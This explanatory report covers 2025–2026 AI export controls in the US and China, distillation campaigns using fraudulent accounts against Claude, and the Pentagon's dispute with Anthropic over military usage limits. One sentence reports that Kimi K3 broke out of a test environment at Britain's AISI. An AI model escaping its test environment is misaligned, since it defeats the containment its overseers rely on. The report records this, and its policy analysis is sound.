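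The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require some way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, smuggled some to China. Tracking would have made that much easier to determine. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now says it will require cloud customers abroad to use its own tracking software. Tracking can't show who is renting a server, even if it shows that the server is in Thailand.

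The third bill, the Match Act, would restrict the machines that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to Chinese chip factories. It's the only one of the three that addresses China's ability to replace American chips with its own.

### Closed weights and the publication exemption

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which created an export control category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that BIS would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and denial for everywhere else. The rule also covered models trained abroad with certain American equipment, so a foreign developer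 could have needed an American licence to export its own model.

The control covered copies of the weights. A customer in India who queried a model through an API received only its output, so the control did not stop American companies from selling access abroad. It mainly affected where they could store their models, and gave them another reason to protect the weights against theft.

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish outweighed the risks at the time, and that the best open models were less powerful than the closed ones it wanted to control. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model for free. Any open release stronger than the previous best, including a Chinese one, would therefore have reduced what the rule covered.

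American export law generally does not apply to information that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Larch, the invented company from the comparison of safety laws, had a model that used 2 × 10^26 operations. If it had kept the weights private, it would have needed a licence to send a copy to a bank in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. But it would have needed no licence to post the same file on a public website, where anyone in the world, including in Brazil and China, could download it.

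Licensing relies on officials checking a known sender, a known recipient and the recipient's intended use. Once people can copy a file freely, officials have no transaction to approve. The government could require permission before the first publication, but that would be a release control, and it would bind only American developers.

The weights control never had much practical effect. Most of the diffusion rule's requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. American companies and allied governments had objected to the rule's effects on them. The November 2026 rule formally removed ECCN 4E091 without replacing it.

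Closed models could still be subject to export controls after the rule was withdrawn. In June 2026, a government export control directive made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Under the withdrawn rule, a developer could work out from a published threshold whether it needed a licence, but Anthropic had no such warning before the directive.

### Model outputs

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a developer that wants its model to write better software might send 100,000 programming problems to a stronger model, discard the answers that fail automatic tests, and train its own model to predict the remaining answers one piece of text at a time. The student learns some of the teacher's methods, and the developer doesn't have to pay experts to write solutions.

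A developer that has the teacher's weights can learn more from each example. At each step in writing a sentence, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, perhaps 70% to one word and 25% to another. A student trained on those probabilities learns that the second word was also reasonable. API customers usually see only the word the model produced, so they need many more examples. Obtaining the teacher's written reasoning can partly make up for this. OpenAI and others hide most of that reasoning, and OpenAI says it stopped an extraction attempt that involved people associated with Moonshot.

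No general US licensing rule covers the answers a model gives through an API. Developers set their own limits instead. Their terms of service usually forbid customers from using outputs to build a competing model, and Anthropic does not offer Claude to companies under Chinese control. Customers need the developer's permission, but someone who wants to distil a model can lie to get it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic therefore has to look for accounts that behave alike, such as thousands that ask closely related questions or share a payment method. By September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers,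 including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

These figures measure how much Chinese developers allegedly collected, but they are weak evidence of how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture, which could be true of some gains even if distillation produced others. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot provide some independent support for Anthropic's claims. People close to both companies told Reuters that the defences had slowed them down, and the defences would not have slowed a developer that did not use the outputs.

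The US government has sided with the American companies. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's models to develop Kimi K3 and of building a platform to avoid detection. A stronger penalty is to put a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This can make future chips harder to get, but the company keeps any model answers it has already collected. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and the company, now called Z.ai, has since published some of the best open models in the world.

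A common objection is that everyone distils. Developers routinely use their largest models to train smaller, cheaper ones, and Nvidia used text from Chinese models to train Nemotron. American developers also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. These developers can do little to stop distillation through copyright, since American law does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author.

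Kratsios accepts part of this. He says the government supports legitimate distillation to make smaller, more efficient models, but that covert copying on an industrial scale is unacceptable. The distinction works reasonably well if it depends on deception, because using fake accounts is wrong whatever the customer does with the answers. Banning the technique of training with another model's outputs would be a poor way to draw it, because the ban would also catch universities, small American companies and perhaps Nvidia.

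### Why the laboratories mention antitrust law

A distiller that one company blocks can turn to another. As Anthropic and OpenAI improved their defences, Moonshot began distilling from models made by Google and Meta, according to one of Reuters' sources. The American companies could respond faster if they shared warnings, for example about a network of accounts that had just lost access to Claude.

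AI companies say antitrust law makes them hesitate to cooperate against distillation. The law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and some of the most useful steps against distillation resemble such agreements. For example, Anthropic and Google might exchange the names of suspicious customers, or agree not to serve a particular reseller. If the reseller turned out to be honest, it could sue them for organising a boycott, and American courts can award three times the loss in such cases. Regulators might also worry that companies would use meetings about distillation to discuss prices or shut out a new competitor.

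The antitrust risk seems much smaller for technical warnings than for joint decisions about customers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A list of internet addresses used by fake accounts resembles that kind of information. But distillation is partly a commercial threat, and a customer who breaks the terms of service is not necessarily a hacker, so companies can't be sure that the same reasoning applies. Official guidance could probably settle the easier cases without a new antitrust exemption.

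Even a perfect joint defence would leave open models available as teachers for distillation. Anyone can download Muse Spark Open or Ergo and generate as many answers, with token probabilities, as their computers allow.

### What the chip controls have achieved

The controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China has 5% of America's computing power, a rough figure but one that fits other evidence. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 because it had too few chips. Customers for large Chinese-made AI servers reportedly wait up to six months. Beijing is also partly responsible for the shortage, since it has discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to have.

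The effect on the models themselves is harder to judge, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would have come to the frontier with unlimited chips. After four years of controls they remained within months of it, partly because they found ways to train more cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap of three to six months could now grow to about nine. It cites the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47. But Artificial Analysis recently changed its method in ways that lowered Chinese scores, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the cloud rule took effect, so the model's score cannot show the effects of that rule.

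American policy has also been inconsistent about how scarce chips should be. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so if all of the nearly 900,000 approved chips had been H200s, they would have had about 1,200 times the computing power that triggers the cloud rule. Some were probably weaker, and many may never have arrived. Still, the administration was willing to let Chinese companies own these chips in China a few months before it restricted their use of similar chips in Malaysia. One argument for the sales, that they earn money for American companies and keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia, also supports allowing rentals. An American regulator would also find it easier to cut off a rental abroad than to recover a chip from Shanghai.

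The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights, if Webster is right that developers short of chips give up less by publishing. Moonshot's trouble with subscriptions is a good example. But ByteDance faces the same controls and keeps Doubao closed, and Z.ai gave other reasons for publishing. The chip shortage is probably one reason among several, and matters most for start-ups without large data centres.

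The cloud rule could strengthen that reason. Two of CNBC's sources said that Moonshot wanted to rent chips in Europe mainly to run its models for customers. If it can no longer rent them, it could publish the weights and let a European company run the model on that company's Blackwells. The rule doesn't appear to require a licence for that, as long as the computing power goes to the host's customers and none of them is Chinese. A deal that sends part of the revenue to Moonshot might raise questions, though. The rule would make Kimi K4 harder for Moonshot to train but give the company another reason to publish it.

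## How China promotes and restricts open models

Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese start-ups have commercial reasons to publish their weights, but Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop them, by law or by other means. Until 2026 the government mostly encouraged them. In October of that year, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the largest Chinese models, but promised automatic licences to developers that publish their weights.

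### Why Beijing has backed open release

Official plans treat open models as part of industrial policy. In January 2026 eight government departments called for a world-class open-source ecosystem and for joint development of AI chips and their software, according to Anews' *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI tech by 2027* (2026). In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness". Webster cautions against reading this as a promise, since Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models.

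A shortage of computing power is one reason for the policy. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing compensates by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. Outsiders can fine-tune a model or make it run faster, but they don't supply the chips that a developer such as Moonshot needs to train its next one.

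Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers win customers from Nvidia. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. DeepSeek's founder told investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding that advantage, although it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. When a model's weights are public, Huawei and its smaller rivals can adapt their chips to it without making a deal with its developer.

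Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model on an isolated network and use it with classified data. A foreign closed model would send that data abroad, and its owner could cut off access, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in China, but its provider could still cut off access. These concerns explain why the state wants copies of the weights, but not why everyone else should have them, since the government could obtain private copies from Alibaba or ByteDance by contract.

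The case for publication abroad rests more on influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". Beijing has also made access to models part of its offer to members of a new international AI organisation in Shanghai. Download figures show that people abroad use Chinese models, but the figures are poor evidence that countries accept Chinese standards and norms as a result. A company in Brazil, for example, can download Qwen, retrain it to behave differently and ignore Chinese views on regulation.

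### Proposals for tiered control

Chinese scholars who support open models also worry that nobody can recall a model once it is released. At a discussion held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file information with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish it only within strict limits.

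Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of chemical or biological weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Finding flaws is part of ordinary programming, so a strict reading of the second criterion would probably ban the publication of most good coding models, including GLM-5.3.

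By early July the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite Reuters. Officials at the meetings suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The talks covered sending model weights abroad and moving core training data across borders, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, but officials had not yet published a draft.

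Meanwhile, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's in August. Webster infers from such releases that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already checks identities and monitors communication online. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen seems more likely to do so.

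Chinese experts also told Webster that American developers, who are ahead, would probably encounter new dangers first. Chinese officials could then see what went wrong and block a domestic release in time. This plan was reasonable when the American lead was six months or more, but it is riskier now that the lead can be as short as two months.

On 9 October, guidelines from the Communist Party and the cabinet called for more active precautions. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reported that these included monitoring, risk warnings and emergency-response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The ministries published their export proposal a week later.

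### What Announcement 48 would control

Since 2001 the commerce ministry has regularly revised a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The 2020 revision added recommendation algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. Most of the recent additions concern industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and batteries. ChinaTalk (2026) describes the catalogue as a set of dependencies that Beijing can use against other countries.

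Announcement 48, of 16 October 2026, would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The table groups the main ones, following Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Subject | Export prohibited | Licence needed |
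|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that pass one of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set performance levels |
| Cyber tools | Generating malicious code and evading detection, above set levels | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set levels |
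| Fake or hidden content | Certain systems that verify whether content is genuine | Detection of AI-generated content; hiding information in images or video |
| Hardware | None | Certain AI and memory chip designs; technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Speech and language | None | Voice recognition of individuals; translation of Chinese and minority languages |

Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Important data is a broader class, which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A developer that trains a model on such data may need a licence to send the weights abroad, even if the model is small and the data stays in China.

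The draft makes an exception if important data is no more than 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the limit would be 30 billion. The developer must also take security precautions, prevent the model from reproducing the data and show that the data has not substantially improved its ability to develop core technology in the field concerned. A separate exception covers important data that anyone can legally obtain.

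The cyber entries are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. GLM-5.3 can turn known flaws into working attacks, though it is not a tool for writing malicious code. A developer of a similar model has to judge for itself whether its product is restricted and needs a licence, or falls under the ban. The promised automatic licences are available only for restricted technology.

### The three thresholds

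For large models, the restricted "core technology" includes the weights, source code, architecture, important checkpoints (versions saved during training) and methods for training the model or running it faster. Any one of the following is enough to trigger control:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten when the developer exports it.

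The compute threshold matches the one in California's law and the withdrawn American rule on weights. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, found that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The most compute any of them had used was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models passed the size threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The last of these shows why the two thresholds give such different results. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many specialised parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Many Chinese developers use this design because it saves computing.

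A common estimate of training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a model needs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Alibaba's actual number of tokens is not needed to see the point. If D were 30 trillion, the result would be:

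C = 6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Alibaba's model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the Chinese compute threshold of 10^26, although the model is 20% over the size threshold. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would need 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP for the same 30 trillion tokens, which would exceed both thresholds. These estimates exclude post-training, which can add substantially to the total.

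On these assumptions, the same model would also fall outside the American state laws but exceed the European threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese regulator that relied on compute alone would miss most of the models that concern it. Counting parameters works better for now, but developers choose how many to use and could stay under a limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion.

The top-ten test makes that kind of avoidance less useful, because a model good enough to worry officials would probably rank highly on at least one measure. The draft counts rankings by overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency and possibly other measures. The rankings can come from "mainstream" Chinese and foreign evaluators and large industrial platforms, but the draft names none. If the ministry accepted OpenRouter's ranking by use, the seven Chinese models in its top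 ten in August would all have qualified, whatever their size.

This gives officials wide discretion and makes planning difficult. A developer could sign a contract for a model ranked eleventh and need a licence by the time it delivered the weights. A model could also drop out of the top ten as rivals improved. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, which would help with the fixed thresholds if it acts quickly. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, so two trillion may soon be ordinary for a large model.

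### How a restricted model could still go abroad

The commerce ministry says export controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. In its answers to journalists, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry treats the main routes for such transfers very differently.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
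| API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| First publication of restricted weights | Automatic licence promised |
| Copy on the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Private copy on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary licence |

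An API is the simplest way to serve foreign customers if the model runs in China, because they receive only its answers. To serve European customers from a data centre in Frankfurt, the developer must first copy the weights there, which is an export. The ministry has not precisely defined a "lightweight" version, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn developers not to assume that calling a model "on-device" is enough.

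The draft can make it easier to give a model to everyone than to one customer, as the American weights rule did. If Moonshot wanted a German cloud company to host an unpublished model with three trillion parameters, a private deal would need an ordinary licence, and officials could examine the German company and its plans. If Moonshot instead published the weights, it would qualify for an automatic licence, and the German company could download them.

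The American rule exempted open release altogether, whereas China would exempt weights that are already public but apparently treat their first publication as an export, which would give officials notice beforehand. The Chinese proposal is therefore stricter on paper for open weights, though the American rule was much harsher towards private exports to most countries. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, compared the Chinese proposal favourably with the American rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

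How strict the proposed controls are in practice will depend on what "automatic" means. The spokesperson said these exports could proceed upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But Akin notes that the government has not released all the details. The most important unknown is whether officials could delay or refuse an automatic licence for a model that worried them.

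The American cloud rule limits the chips that developers can get for their own clouds abroad, which makes the offer for those clouds less useful. The rule already gives developers a reason to let foreign companies host their models instead, and under the Chinese draft, the easiest way to give those companies the weights is to publish them. Together, the two governments' rules may therefore encourage open release.

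### Registration and the Manus case

Most of Announcement 48 is still a proposal, but one part took effect on the day of publication. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the list, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

A company has to register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or comes under foreign ownership or control that gives a foreigner control of the technology. The ministry can add other cases later. Exporters must identify themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use, and the expected value of the deal, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to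 open release and to code shared within a corporate group.

Registration is different from a licence. Its stated purposes are to show the government what companies want to export and to prevent risks in the meantime. It should also inform the final rules by showing officials which releases each threshold covers. But developers face uncertainty because they have to apply definitions that may still change.

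The rule on foreign control responds to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The case did not involve open weights. Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for roughly $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, and barred them from leaving the country, according to OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*. A security review led by China's main planning agency later forced the companies to reverse the sale.

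Under Announcement 48, a company in Manus's position would have to register before the sale and might eventually need an export licence. Moving its headquarters to Singapore would not exempt technology it had developed in China. Rules on outbound investment that took effect in July already apply export law to technology transfers within foreign investments, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. One open question, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), is when a minority investment gives a foreign shareholder "actual control".

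State media present this as a response to American pressure. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* says that American limits on investment in Chinese AI led some funds to demand that companies they had invested in leave China. It cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its staff and technology to the United States. Such a move can take unpublished code and skilled people out of China, whereas publishing weights leaves the company and its staff there. This may be why the government treats relocation and the release of weights so differently.

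### After the comment deadline

The public comment period ended on 15 November. An article from Akin dated 20 November and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal. Both described the deadline as upcoming, so they may have been out of date when they were published. Still, they are some evidence that the final catalogue had not been issued by early December. If so, the registration rule remains in force and the licence requirements have not taken effect.

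Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at Beijing Dacheng Law Offices who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had already revised some of the draft's AI entries after the first version. They said the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. Major changes in the companies' favour are therefore less likely than if November had been their first chance to comment, but many details of automatic licensing still have to be settled.

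### What companies have done so far

Two companies used the new registration system within a week. On 22 October the account Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then proceeded with open release and licensing abroad. English-language headlines called the companies "cleared", which makes registration sound more like a permit than the announcement does. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The account had good reason to choose encouraging examples, and nobody has said how many other companies applied.

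The registrations suggest that the system can work quickly and that developers think it covers open release. They also suggest that the rules may reach widely, since DeepSeek registered even though none of its models exceeded two trillion parameters at the time and no Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek may have registered because of a top-ten ranking or an entry on other technology, or to be safe.

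Alibaba's response looks more restrictive. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that the company had introduced its latest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. The timing suggests that the draft rules played a part, but Alibaba had already kept some of its largest models closed for commercial reasons. Moonshot faced the same draft rules and published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the rules did not force large developers to keep their models closed.

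The rules were more clearly linked to a change in the models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive cyber skills and stronger defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that removes offensive skills has less reason to worry that officials will classify its model as a banned cyber tool.

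Even here, the announcement is unlikely to be the only cause. Moonshot published its model 19 days after the draft appeared, which is enough time to train a model to refuse more requests, but not to remove hacking material from the original training data and retrain a flagship model. The companies might have started earlier, since the ministry had consulted major developers before publishing the draft.

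They had other reasons to act. CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AISI, which was bad publicity for Moonshot. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon have cyber and biological skills that could do real harm. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 came two months before the export proposal.

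Ding and Anderson give no test scores, so it is difficult to say how much safer the newer models are. Xiaojian Li, whose company Fangcun AI works on AI safety, told them that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data was cost-effective but imperfect. Defensive and offensive skills also overlap, so a model that finds a flaw for a system's owner may find the same flaw for an attacker, who can fine-tune an open-weight version to help with the rest of the attack.

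### A closing door or managed openness

Some observers think Announcement 48 will eventually end the open release of China's best models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, asks whether developers outside China will be able to rely on future releases. These developers have reason to worry, because the proposal covers most future Chinese flagship models and establishes that sending their weights abroad is an export. Once a licensing system exists, officials could tighten it by narrowing the promise of automatic approval, without creating a new kind of control.

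Beijing would also gain bargaining power. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary that welcomes the proposal, says that China used to worry about losing access to foreign technology and now has technology that others want. It presents the controls as a counterweight to American restrictions on chips. However, Beijing could threaten to withhold only future models, because users would keep the weights they had already downloaded, whereas a factory cut off from Chinese rare earths eventually runs out.

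The other reading is that the government wants to keep most models open while gaining the power to stop an exceptional one. Before the draft existed, Webster described the policy this way, as an attempt to have both development and security with the balance still undecided. Announcement 48 fits his description well, because ministries that wanted to end open release would have had little reason to exclude public weights and promise automatic licences for new ones. The draft also includes the tiers that Chen proposed in May, with most technology free to export, a licence for frontier models and a ban on some sensitive uses.

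The early evidence favours managed openness. Registrations were quick for at least two companies, and Moonshot published a new flagship after the draft came out. But the government has not yet had to decide about a Chinese model that is clearly ahead of American ones, or one that could seriously threaten Chinese networks. Delaying or refusing the release of such a model would show that officials meant to use the control. Developers might also agree privately to keep a model closed, making it hard for outsiders to tell official pressure from a commercial decision like Alibaba's.

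## Government contracts and disputes over terms of use

A government can also influence developers as a customer. It chooses which models its agencies and contractors use, and it can refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. A closed developer has some influence in return, because it can limit how a government uses its model as a condition of sale. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use. When the company refused, the Pentagon tried to exclude it from defence work.

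### What each side can withhold

Direct payments from the Pentagon are small for a frontier developer. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The department has much more influence through its contractors, since it can tell them which AI they may use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic estimated that losing federal agencies and defence contractors as customers would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a reason to overstate the loss in a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

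Closed developers usually control use by training the model to refuse some requests, running safeguards that can block others, and making customers agree to a usage policy. They lose much of this control on military systems. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its monitoring safeguard cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the results. The company also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after deployment. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow it.

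Anthropic could still withhold its next model, which is a serious threat when better models come out every few months. Replacing a supplier also takes work. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that the military had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that an analyst expected removing it to be "painful".

### The dispute from 2025 to March 2026

The Pentagon's terms allowed more uses than Anthropic's commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. Despite these limits, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

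In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services.

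Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation is for companies that endanger national security, while using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to it.

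Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the military and host Claude on their clouds.

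The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. It was still the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

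### Who decides what a model may do

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want either of the disputed uses, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a company setting limits beyond the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to its bans. A commander could hardly rely on this in combat, but the Pentagon would have known about the bans when planning an operation.

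The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also said that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine scattered data that agencies may lawfully hold into detailed profiles of millions of people. Amodei said that he was describing the limits of the technology, not second-guessing military operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

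If neither side wanted these uses at the time, they were mostly arguing about who would decide later. A clause that permits any lawful use gives the developer no say if the law or official policy changes. The Pentagon can rewrite its main directive on autonomous weapons by itself, but it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change a ban in the contract. However, voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives, and another company might impose limits that had little to do with safety. The Pentagon therefore had a good reason to prefer a supplier that accepted its terms, but this does not explain why it also needed to stop its contractors from using Claude.

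### Two laws and two court rulings

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The federal district court in northern California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to pause the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

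| Measure | What it covered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products | California court ruled against most of the agencies that acted on it |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | Everything a military contractor does | Ruled unlawful; the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
| Designation under Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supplies for the Pentagon's national security systems | Ruled unlawful |
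| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The Pentagon's supply chain, including subcontractors | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The California court held that this meant covert attacks, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The appeals court found no such requirement in the Supply Chain Security Act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this act also required malicious intent.

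The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean but conflict on free speech. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

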